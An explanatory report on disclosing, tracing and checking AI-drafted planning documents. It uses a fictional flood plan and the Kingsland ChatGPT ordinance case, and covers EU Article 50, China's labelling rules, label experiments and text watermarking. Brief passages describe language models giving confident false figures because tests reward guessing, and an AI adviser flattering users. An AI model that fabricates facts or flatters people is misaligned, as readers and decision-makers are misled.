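# Making AI-Generated Policy and Planning Documents Identifiable, Traceable and Verifiable

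## What the three requirements ask of an AI-written plan

Planning content is the text, tables, maps and images that support a public policy or plan. Governments, city planners and consultants now draft some of it with generative AI, software that produces text or images from a written instruction. Such content is commonly expected to meet three requirements. It should be identifiable, so that readers can tell AI was used; traceable, so that someone can reconstruct where it came from and who handled it; and verifiable, so that someone other than the author can check it.

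The documents vary widely. A zoning plan fixes what owners may build on each plot of land. A flood adaptation plan sets out how a town will cope with higher water, usually with maps, costs and a list of works. A draft national policy may draw on an AI-assisted search of existing law or a simulation of the policy's effects; Medaglia (2025) describes both uses in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*. A consultation summary condenses what residents wrote to the council. The American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA* describes how four researchers tested ChatGPT on this task, using public feedback from Hamilton, New Zealand. A rendering is a picture of a street or building that does not exist yet. Pho (2026), in *People can’t stop AI-generating visions of San Francisco*, found people on both sides of the city's housing debate using AI-generated renderings, and *The urban right to AI*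 (2026) warns that such pictures can work as "evidence-like artifacts" in planning.

The city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of some 20,000 people, found data-center regulations proposed in another county and had ChatGPT adapt them, Steven Hsieh reports in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). The council passed the resulting ordinance unanimously, and one member praised whoever had put it together, according to Wilkins (2026) in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*. Nobody had told the council about the AI. The ordinance included a zoning district that the city reportedly does not have, writes Downing (2026) in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, and the council later rescinded the ordinance.

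### How a language model writes

Suppose the fictional town of Saltmere needs a flood plan. It has 9,000 people and sits at the mouth of a river. The council hires a consultant, who uses a language model to help draft forty pages: a history of past floods, a proposal to raise the river embankment by 60 centimetres, an estimate of how many homes this would protect, a flood map, a summary of 230 residents' comments, and a rendering of the new riverside path.

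A language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of existing writing to predict what text comes next. It writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the chapter on Saltmere's embankment is complete.

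When a model continues the half-sentence "The 1987 flood damaged", it gives numbers high probabilities because a number often follows in reports of this kind. The correct number, 412 homes, will probably get the highest probability if the consultant has pasted in the town's flood survey. If the survey exists only on paper in the town hall, the model may write a different number in an equally fluent sentence.

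People in the field call a plausible false statement of this sort a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces it to the training data, which carries no labels for true and false. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a model cannot predict a rare, arbitrary fact such as someone's birthday from other text. The accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), adds that scoring makes the problem worse. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers end up building models that answer even when unsure. On one factual test, an older OpenAI model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while a newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer about half the time.

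Models have since become more accurate. In autumn 2026, the most accurate model scored 68% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from which its makers have removed the questions that had become too easy. A different model had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals, so that model answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. Fabricated citations, which refer to works that do not exist, have also become rarer. Xexéo's *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) reports that references from a 2026 version of ChatGPT are almost all correct. But a local plan is full of facts that few texts contain, such as the height of one wall or the name of one zoning district. Not everybody uses the best model,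 either. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) points out that the Kingsland manager had a free account, with limited access to the most advanced models.

### From proofreading to full generation

Saltmere's consultant gave AI only part of the job. *Generative AI for Urban Planning and Design* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, found that the tools could draft text, make design images and build simple three-dimensional models, but could not yet produce a comprehensive, regulation-compliant plan independently. When people and software share the drafting, there is often no yes-or-no answer to whether AI wrote the plan.

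Xexéo proposes describing AI involvement on several separate scales. The basic ones cover form (how far AI changed the wording and structure of existing text, from 0 to 4), generation (how new text was produced, 0 to 5) and evaluation (who reviewed it, 0 to 4). Further scales cover the purpose of the AI use, who was in control, and whether anyone could reconstruct the process. The table places some things the consultant might do on these scales. The last column applies the Planning Inspectorate's guidance, *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, as if Saltmere's papers had gone to the Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals and examinations in England and Wales.

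| Use of AI in the flood plan | Level | Declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling and grammar | Form 1 or 2 | No |
| Polish the wording, paragraph by paragraph | Form 3 | Depends whether the rewrite is substantial |
| Rearrange the argument of a chapter | Form 4 | Probably |
| Translate a resident's comment | Purpose: transform existing text | Yes |
| Summarise 230 comments | Purpose: transform existing text | Yes, with the originals attached |
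| Draft a chapter from a detailed prompt | Generation 3 | Yes |
| Draft the whole plan from a one-line prompt | Generation 2 | Yes |

The bottom two rows look out of order because Xexéo's generation scale measures how elaborate the exchange with the model was. A one-line prompt therefore ranks below a detailed one, even though it leaves more to the model. The control scale captures that difference, which is a fair argument for having more than one scale. Using several scales takes more effort, and Xexéo concedes that the ratings will be falsely precise if people cannot reliably tell neighbouring levels apart.

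Researchers who build detection software have also given up the simple division between human and AI text. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) sorts text into four classes: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI-generated. *MixDetect* (2026) aims to measure how much AI edited a text, and where.

Institutions still need to decide which uses of AI their rules cover, and they tend to focus on those that affect a document's substance. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, covers content that algorithms have "significantly altered or generated". The Town and Regional Planning Journal's *AI and Generative-AI use* lets authors polish their language with AI but forbids AI-generated findings, policy recommendations and maps.

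Any line based on the text will miss a model's influence on which options a plan considers. Suppose the consultant asks the model for ways to protect Saltmere, and it suggests a higher embankment, pumps and flood doors. She then writes every word of the chapter herself but never considers whether the lowest street should move uphill, so the model has still set the range of choices. In Infrastructure news' *AI Can Design Cities, But Can It Understand What Matters To People?*, the urban design professors Abeer Elshater and Hisham Abusaada describe a similar habit. A model asked about a congested street may suggest widening it, even where that would harm walking and heritage.

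### Three questions about one plan

Each requirement answers a different question about the Saltmere plan.

Identifiability means that a reader or a machine can tell that AI generated or substantially altered a piece of content. Traceability means that someone can work out which model, inputs, edits and people were behind the content. Verifiability means that someone other than the author can check whether the content is correct and sound, though a verifiable plan may still be wrong.

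The three requirements, that a plan be identifiable, traceable and verifiable, don't seem to have been coined as a set by any single person or body. *AI Output Disclosures* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, refers to methods to make AI outputs "more identifiable and traceable". *AI Usage Cards* (2023) proposed a different set of three for research writing: transparency about AI use, integrity of the content, and accountability for it.

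A plan can meet one requirement without meeting the others. For example, the Saltmere plan could carry a clear and accurate notice on its cover, "drafted with AI", and still wrongly give the number of flooded homes on page 12 as 1,140 when the survey figure is 412.

The consultant might instead have kept every prompt, the model's version, all the intermediate drafts and the name of whoever approved each page, and the figures might also be right. An inspector could then see from the log that she only ever asked about keeping the river where it is, and that nobody at the council questioned this, but the plan would still reflect that poor judgement. Xexéo makes the same point about factual errors, which a text with complete logs can still contain.

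In another case, an engineer has rechecked every line of a plan and it is all correct, but nobody mentions that a model wrote most of it. Residents can check every number but don't know where the plan came from.

Kingsland's council could not tell that AI was involved when it voted. The drafting still turned out to be unusually traceable, because a public records request produced the manager's ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions.

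In practice the properties help each other. An inspector who has the log can go straight to the source of the 412 figure. But the properties can also interfere with each other. NIST cautions that information about origin can create a false sense of trust, and NTIA cautions that authenticated content is not necessarily true. A Saltmere councillor who sees a tidy record of approvals may assume that somebody has checked the sums.

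### Does origin matter if the plan is good?

Many people would argue that AI-written plans should be compared with the work of human planners, who also make mistakes. The American Planning Association's *Planning Ethics and Generative AI* applies this reasoning to bias and recommends that planners measure it against the bias already present in planning. According to Wilkins, one of the faults in Kingsland was the manager's failure to hold the public hearing that state law required, which had nothing to do with software. Two British councils have written a similar view into their rules. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* says the method of production is "not itself material to decision-making", and Highland Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that using AI gives an application neither more nor less weight.

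This view is right about the merits of a plan, since whether an embankment is high enough doesn't depend on who or what calculated its height. Both councils still ask for a declaration.

One reason is that readers cannot see quality directly. Saltmere's councillors have one evening to read forty pages, so they will concentrate on the parts where they expect problems. In a human draft, careless prose is some warning of careless work. A language model's draft lacks that warning because, as the surveyors' professional body RICS notes, the text sounds authoritative whether or not the information is accurate. The errors may also be in different places. A consultant who doesn't know how many homes flooded will often write "several hundred", while a model may give an exact figure anyway. Readers who know that AI drafted the chapter can start by checking the exact local figures.

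It is unclear how much weight this argument deserves. The praise in Kingsland is one anecdote, and nobody knows whether a notice would have made the council read more carefully. Medaglia lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, among the risks of AI in policy evaluation, so a notice could even make some readers less careful. The argument may also stop applying if models come to make fewer mistakes than consultants, because it would then make sense for councillors to check the human-written chapters first.

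The argument from responsibility looks more durable. Mid Devon wants applicants to confirm that a competent professional can defend any professional evidence they submit, and RICS stresses that liability for a hallucinated claim falls on the practitioner, not the software provider. A consultant can explain a count of flooded homes at a hearing only if she counted them herself or checked the model's number against the survey. Kingsland's manager said that every ordinance gets human review. However, the AI Governance Institute points out that some sessions lasted as little as three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda, and that an anti-discrimination policy passed four days after a single prompt, unchanged except for contact details. Review may have happened outside the chat window, but the chat history can't settle whether it did.

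Drafters are not the best judges of when to mention AI. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, put hypothetical situations to 727 people and found that readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. The gap widened when the writer let the AI take the lead, because readers then saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. The situations involved writing such as cover letters, tutorials and blog posts, so the result may not apply to planning offices, but it gives little support for leaving disclosure to the author's discretion.

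The objection fails outright for public consultation. A resident's letter makes an argument, but it is also evidence that a resident holds a view, and a letter from a person who does not exist is no such evidence, however well argued. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* also argues that an AI-written planning objection takes little effort to produce, while planning officers must read and record it like any other. Some AI-written representations contain fabricated policy or case law, according to the Local Government Association's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*.

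But the American Planning Association's *ChatGPT* observes that the same tools can help people with English as a second language to express their views. Anda Bologa, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, similarly objects to watermarks (hidden patterns that mark a text as AI-generated) because they may reveal only that the writer needed help with the language. Saltmere's council needs to know whether a letter represents a real resident's views, and it cannot tell that just from knowing that AI was used.

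The council's own summary of the 230 comments raises the same problem. The Planning Inspectorate refuses to accept such summaries without the original documents, because a summary may omit something that bears on the decision. If the model leaves out the one comment about the nursing home behind the embankment, the summary will still seem complete to anyone who has not read the letters.

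## Visible labels and the duty to disclose

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear without special software, such as "drafted with AI" on the cover of the Saltmere plan or the letters "AI" in the corner of a picture. It is the simplest way to make content identifiable, but it is only a statement by the publisher. A label on the cover is lost when a journalist copies a paragraph out of chapter 3, and a publisher can leave the label off entirely. Labels are therefore useful only if somebody has a duty to apply them and does so. The European Union created such a duty in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

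### Who must label what

Article 50 sets separate duties for the provider of an AI system and its deployer. The provider (OpenAI, in the case of ChatGPT) must mark the system's output in a form that software can recognise, usually with a watermark or signed metadata. Tools that only do standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the user's input, are exempt.

The deployer must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a deep fake, meaning a realistic but misleading image, recording or video. It must do the same for text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The provider's hidden mark does not fulfil this duty, because readers can't see it.

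The wording is open to interpretation, and the European Commission explains its reading in guidelines, the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated readers can access it. It informs the public if it is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest, whether local or national, include public administration, public security and environmental protection. One of the Commission's examples is a storm warning that a weather institute posts on social media.

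A flood plan on a town's website easily meets all three tests, but a draft that the consultant emails to the councillors does not, because internal documents are not published text. This part of Article 50 would not have helped Kingsland's councillors unless the draft had also been published, for instance in an online agenda. It is also unclear whether the duty covers ordinances, because telling people what they may build is not obviously the same as informing them, and none of the Commission's examples is a law or a plan.

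Suppose that Saltmere is in an EU member state. Its council has hired a consultant, so it is not obvious which of them is the deployer. Under the guidelines, an organisation is still the deployer if contractors operate the AI on its behalf and under its control, but a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not. By the same logic, Saltmere's council is the deployer if it decided that the consultant should use AI and for what. If it simply ordered a flood plan, the consultant's firm is the deployer and has to take reasonable steps to ensure that the plan is labelled when somebody else publishes it, for example through a clause in the contract. A council therefore seems to escape the labelling duty if it never asks how its consultant works. Residents who use ChatGPT to write to the council about their own street are not deployers either,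 because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

The Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, but the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their formal adoption, and so their application, until every translation was ready. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), dates from July and was last updated on 5 November. There the Commission describes the guidelines as adopted, but lists only 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, with Romanian missing. Their adoption status matters little because they are non-binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and Article 50 applies with or without them.

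Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking output, but deployers got no extension. Text that the consultant drafted in July and the council published in September needs a label. A deep fake that she made in July does not need one, whenever the council publishes it, although the Commission encourages deployers to label older deep fakes too.

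Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaches, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. Penalties may be much weaker for a town council, because Article 99 of the Act lets each member state decide to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

### When a review replaces the label

For planning, the exception to the duty to label text matters more than the duty itself. A deployer does not have to label text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission treats these as separate conditions, and text that fails either one needs a label.

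Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text, which must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that someone with the power to approve, change or reject the text uses that power on substantive grounds, which also includes fact-checking. It is not enough to correct the grammar, have a policy on paper, run the text through another AI system, or approve it after a quick glance.

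The difference between the two routes matters to a town of 9,000 people, which probably doesn't employ a flood engineer. Under the review route, somebody who understands flood defences has to read the embankment chapter. Under the control route, the head of planning could qualify without being an engineer, as long as she has real power to stop the document and has had its facts and sources checked.

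Neither route requires the text to be correct. If the reviewer checks the plan's figures against the flood survey but misses the 1,140 on page 12, the council has still reviewed the plan and may publish it without a label. But the exception lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the sign-off. If the head of planning approves the plan on Thursday and a colleague has a model rewrite the summary for the website on Friday, the new summary needs either its own review or a label.

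Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The public must be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them, for instance from a notice at the front of the plan. The holder can be a function or an organisation, so "Saltmere Town Council, Planning Department" would be enough.

The record-keeping is light and is set out in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drew up for the Commission and published in June 2026. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can prove compliance more simply, while everyone else has to explain what they do instead. According to *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board of member states have formally assessed the Code as adequate for proving compliance.

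Commitment 4 of the Code covers the exception. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Any other signatory, such as a council or consultancy, needs a policy that includes at least the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the staff and procedures that ensure review before publication. The Code explicitly exempts signatories from documenting individual reviews. Saltmere could therefore satisfy Commitment 4 with a two-page policy and have nothing on file to show that anyone reviewed the flood plan. Drafting records are needed to prove that a particular review took place.

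### The flood plan in three versions

The table shows how these rules apply to three versions of the Saltmere plan. It omits the first tests because all three versions are public documents about flood risk, so the answers are the same for each.

| Question | Published unreviewed | Reviewed and signed off | Signed off, with an AI rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a suitable person check the substance and the facts? | No | Yes | Yes, for the text |
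| Does someone hold editorial responsibility? | Makes no difference | Yes, a named official | Yes, a named official |
| Does the text need a label? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the picture need a label? | No AI picture | No AI picture | Yes, if it could pass for authentic or truthful |

For the unreviewed plan, the council can use a free EU icon from the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* or an equivalent label of its own. The icon shows the capital letters "AI", either alone or with the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several member states, people noticed all the designs, but those with a word were clearer. The label belongs near the headline or in a notice at the start of the text, and the council may label only the chapters that AI wrote. A sentence in the website's terms of use would not count, because readers have to see the label when they first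 encounter the text, without looking for it.

An official who signs a forty-page plan takes responsibility for it, but if she only skimmed it, the plan fails the review condition and still needs a label. Outsiders can't tell from her signature whether she reviewed the plan or skimmed it.

It is harder to decide whether the rendering of the riverside path is a deep fake. Under the Act, a deep fake is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the riverside path counts as existing even though it hasn't been built.

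The remaining condition, whether people would be misled, depends on where they see the picture. It probably fools nobody in a chapter on proposals with the caption "possible view in 2030", because readers expect to see something not yet built. On a poster without a caption, some people may take it for a photograph. The Commission wants deployers to consider children, older people and others in the foreseeable audience who are easily misled, and it doesn't matter whether the deployer meant to deceive.

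A rendering can also misrepresent the project itself. Suppose the model draws a family looking over a low wall at the water, but the planned embankment, 60 centimetres higher than today's, would block that view. Although everybody knows that the picture shows the future, it still misrepresents what the council proposes. The Commission's closest example is an advertising image that makes a product look better than it is, which does count as a deep fake.

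If the rendering is a deep fake, the review of the plan doesn't exempt it from labelling, because the review exception covers only text. The Act has a lighter regime for evidently artistic or creative works, but the Commission holds that the informative character prevails when a picture is both creative and informative. The council would have to put a visible label on the picture itself, for example in the top right corner. An architect who painted the same misleading view by hand would not need a label. The Commission's examples of deep fakes include no maps. If the flood map showed the wrong streets under water, it could be said to resemble a real place and to appear truthful, but the definition was plainly written for other kinds of content.

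### Visible and hidden labels in China

In China, whether a text needs a label depends much less on what happened after the model wrote it. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, have applied since 1 September 2025. They require services that generate text, pictures, audio or video to add two kinds of label. The first is a visible or audible notice, which in text can appear at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between. The second is a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service.

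The measures also apply to platforms on which people share content. Users who post AI-generated material must declare it. The platform checks the file for a hidden label and, if it finds one, tells readers that the post is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user has declared the use of AI, it tells readers that the post may be AI-generated. If it finds neither a label nor a declaration but detects other signs of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI-generated content.

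The measures make no exception for human review. A Chinese city that posts an AI-drafted flood plan on a social platform has to declare it even if engineers have checked every page. The measures still leave a gap, because a user can ask the AI service for output without the visible notice. The service may agree if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep a log of such requests for at least six months. Because the measures regulate online services, they also have little effect on a plan that the city prints and hands out at a meeting.

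A resident of Saltmere who sees no label can't tell whether the council used AI. A resident of the Chinese city is more likely to know that AI was used, but the notice doesn't show whether the engineers checked the plan.

### What labels do to readers

The case for labels depends on readers doing something useful with them. Two large experiments have tested labels on policy texts, the closest researchers have come to testing them on a document like a flood plan.

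In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a round "AI" icon. These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in learning more about the policy. Their support for it did not change measurably.

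In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model had written it, some saw a label saying a human policy expert had written it, and some saw no label. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so any effect was small. Nearly all participants accepted the label, so disbelief does not explain the result.

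In both studies, a label hardly affected what people thought of a policy. One found that the label made the text seem less accurate, but the American study found no significant effect on perceived accuracy. The word "expert" in the American label may have reassured people, or the two groups of readers may differ. Both experiments date from mid-2024, when about half of the British respondents who were asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. When Wang and colleagues explained generative AI to people beforehand, the label reduced perceived accuracy by less, contrary to their prediction. The effect could well be smaller now that AI is familiar.

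The evidence so far suggests that AI labels reduce trust in accurate texts as well as inaccurate ones, which makes even a small loss of trust a problem. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. The researchers thought that readers took the label to mean that AI had done everything without supervision. Readers who react like this would lose as much trust in Saltmere's correct figure of 412 flooded homes as in the false 1,140.

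More specific labels may work better, though not simply because they are longer. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* also describes a study in which naming the sources behind an AI-written article reduced the loss of trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice with 2,610 people, in which a plain notice that the adviser was an AI had no detectable effect. Warnings that the AI tended to flatter its users made people see it as somewhat less objective, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) discusses an experiment in which detailed statements about human oversight and error reporting lowered trust, while a single line did not, but its sample of 34 news readers is too small to support a general rule. For Saltmere, a short notice that points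 to the flood survey looks like a better choice than a page of assurances.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, even when disclosure was mandatory. A council that expects to lose trust this way has a good reason to look for an exception to the duty to disclose.

### Can accountability replace disclosure?

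The review exception rests on the idea that readers need someone to be accountable for a text more than they need to know how it was produced. *Want governments to trust AI?*, a Substack post by fermonge, takes this idea further. It argues that people mostly care whether content is accurate and will soon ignore the AI icon as they ignore cookie notices, while supervisors spend their time checking for labels when they could be looking for false or harmful content. The post proposes that governments instead use their power as buyers to demand contracts that set a minimum level of accuracy, impose liability for harmful errors, and give citizens a way to reach a human.

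This argument is persuasive for the kind of service fermonge mainly addresses, such as a chatbot that answers citizens' questions. A city can check a thousand of the chatbot's answers and withhold payment if too many are wrong. This gives the city better information than an icon on every reply.

An accuracy clause is harder to apply to a flood plan, because there is only one plan and the council can't measure an error rate over many cases. Somebody has to check the plan itself to tell whether the consultant met the contract, and a mistake in the embankment's height might not be discovered until the next flood, long after the final payment. The contract also protects the council but not the residents, who can't enforce it and may never see it. In Kingsland, the city manager used a free ChatGPT account, so there was no contract that could have included an accuracy clause.

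fermonge writes that the labelling duty disappears once someone assumes editorial responsibility, and sums this up as "Accountability substitutes for disclosure". That is only half of the exception. Without the review, the official who signs is accountable for something that nobody has checked, and the text needs a label.

The main objection to the exception is that it will cover most of the text the rule is meant to label. Public authorities rarely publish a plan without some kind of approval, and somebody is nearly always legally responsible for it. If those approvals count as review, most official text will carry no label. Residents then can't tell whether an unlabelled text was written without AI, written by AI and checked by an expert, or written by AI and published unchecked by a council that broke the law. Nobody yet knows how widely organisations will rely on the exception. *Who has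 to say it was AI?* examines how European news organisations apply it, but the study is still under way and doesn't cover planning offices.

Readers also seem to want more than the law gives them. Prajod argues that the Act assumes human oversight makes disclosure unnecessary, an assumption readers may not share. Of the 34 people in the news experiment, 24 wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news. *AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024) tested Article 50 against a representative survey of Dutch news readers, and Prajod cites it as further evidence that the rules don't match what audiences expect. But the headline experiments suggest that people may well ask for labels in a survey and then make poor use of them.

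The objection is strongest where the review is weak. Residents lose little by not knowing that a model wrote the first draft of the Saltmere plan if an engineer has checked every figure, but if the head of planning spent three minutes on it, residents lose the one warning that might have made them look more closely. The Commission's definition of review separates these cases well, but an inspector who asks Saltmere for evidence may get only the two-page policy, because the Code doesn't require more. The Kingsland manager's assurance of human review would have been hard to disprove under the European rules too.

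Authorities can easily do more than the exception demands. Australia's National AI Centre's *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2026) carries a note that AI helped to produce it and that the centre's team kept full review and editorial control. Saltmere could go further and print "Drafted with AI; figures checked against the 1987 flood survey by the town's consulting engineer" under the title, with the engineer's name. Residents would then know that AI was used, whom to question and which source to check.

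## How text watermarks work and what they prove

The provider of an AI system builds a text watermark into the words as the model generates them. Unlike a label, the watermark therefore doesn't depend on the council to add it, and it stays with the words when somebody copies them.

Text watermarking works because a language model often has several good words to choose from. The lower streets of Saltmere can be described as "vulnerable", "prone" or "exposed" to flooding, and the model normally uses a random number to pick one. With a watermark, the choice also depends on a secret key. The text reads normally and contains no hidden characters, but anyone who has the key can check whether the words match it more often than they would by chance.

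### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a version that comes down to counting. For each new token, the software does four things:

1. It runs the previous token through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking number.
2. It uses this number to sort the model's whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
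3. It adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It picks a token according to those probabilities.

The researchers often used a bonus of 2, which multiplies the weight of a green token by about 7.4 (e²) relative to a red one. If two synonyms are equally likely and only one is green, the bonus makes the green one appear 88% of the time. The watermark has almost no effect on words that have no good alternative. If the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% probability after "Barack", for example, that probability stays above 99% even when "Obama" is red.

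To check a text, the detector sorts the vocabulary again for every token and counts the green ones. It needs the hash function and the random number generator, which the provider can keep secret, but it doesn't need the model. It then calculates

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens counted, s is the number of green tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In a text without the watermark, about γT tokens are green by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around γT. So z is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds γT. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest reporting a watermark if z is above 4, which happens by chance in about 3 of 100,000 unmarked texts.

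If half the vocabulary is on the green list (γ = 0.5), an unmarked passage of 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 130 tokens are green, z is (130 − 100) / 7.1, or about 4.2. Only about one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high, so the detector reports a watermark.

Now suppose the model had a real choice for only 40 of the 200 tokens. Again, 65% of those, or 26, are green. The other 160 tokens had only one acceptable option each, so about half of them, 80, are green by chance. The total is 106, and z is about 0.85. Roughly one in five unmarked passages would score at least as high, so this score is not good evidence of a watermark, even though the software marked this passage in the same way as the previous one.

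Many passages in plans resemble the second case. The embankment chapter has to quote the flood regulations word for word, name the streets correctly and give the number of damaged homes as 412, so the model can't choose other words there. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the same problem in their tests. They detected 98.4% of marked 200-token passages, written in the style of news articles by a small model of the time, and the passages they missed were typically ones in which the model reproduced memorised human text. Statutory wording is text of that kind. The model has much more freedom when it describes the new riverside path.

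A longer text can make up for a weak signal, but slowly, because z grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. At the second passage's rate, the detector would need about 4,400 tokens, or some 3,300 words, to reach a z of 4, compared with 180 tokens at the first passage's rate. A detector might therefore find the watermark in a whole chapter on the embankment but not in a single paragraph that a resident disputes.

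Plans also contain many repeated phrases. The green list depends on the previous token, so a phrase such as "Saltmere Town Council" gets the same colours every time. If a human author uses a phrase two hundred times and it happens to be green, the green count rises and could produce a false positive. To address this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to count each repeated phrase only once, so a repetitive forty-page plan contains less evidence than its length suggests.

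### A tournament between words

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this. It draws several candidates for the next token using the model's own probabilities, then compares them in a knockout tournament (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). The secret key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round.

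Suppose the model has written "The lower streets are especially" and the software draws four candidates: "vulnerable" twice, "prone" once and "exposed" once. The same word can come up more than once because likely words are drawn more often. The key gives them these scores:

| Candidate | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| vulnerable | 0 | 1 |
| prone | 1 | 0 |
| exposed | 1 | 1 |

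In the first round, "prone" beats one copy of "vulnerable" and "exposed" beats the other. In the second round, "exposed" beats "prone" and goes into the plan. A coin toss would have settled any tie. If the preceding four tokens were different, the scores would be different too, so the software doesn't consistently favor "exposed". If each match has exactly two competitors, each word's chance of being chosen, averaged over the random scores, equals the probability that the model gave it. Matches with more competitors leave a stronger watermark but somewhat reduce the quality of the text.

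The researchers generally used 30 rounds. To detect the mark, the software recalculates each token's score for every round and averages the results. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text averages higher because tokens with high scores tended to win.

SynthID-Text also depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives a formula for this effect in the first round. Let C be the probability that two candidates are the same word. If they are the same, the key can't affect which word wins, and the winner has a score of 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, since it gets a 0 only when both words have a 0. The winner's overall chance of a 1 is therefore 1/2 + (1 − C)/4. With four equally likely synonyms, C is 1/4 and the chance is 69%. When the model gives one number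 a 95% probability, C is at least 0.90 and the chance is at most about 52%, close to the 50% expected in unmarked text.

Google tested the effect on quality by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers. Dathathri and colleagues compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses without finding a statistically significant difference. Human raters who compared answers side by side didn't notice a loss of quality either. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out that Google ran the live test itself, published only aggregate results, and used the setting that preserves the probabilities by design. But their own experiment supports the finding. They generated answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark, using two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). A standard measure of how natural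 the text looks changed by 0.3%, which is within the random variation between two ordinary runs.

The live test measured whether users liked the text, not how often a detector could find the mark. Nemecek and colleagues measured detection, with much less encouraging results. With the threshold set so that 1% of unmarked texts would test positive, they detected 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. They used a simple average of the scores, and a more sophisticated detector might do better.

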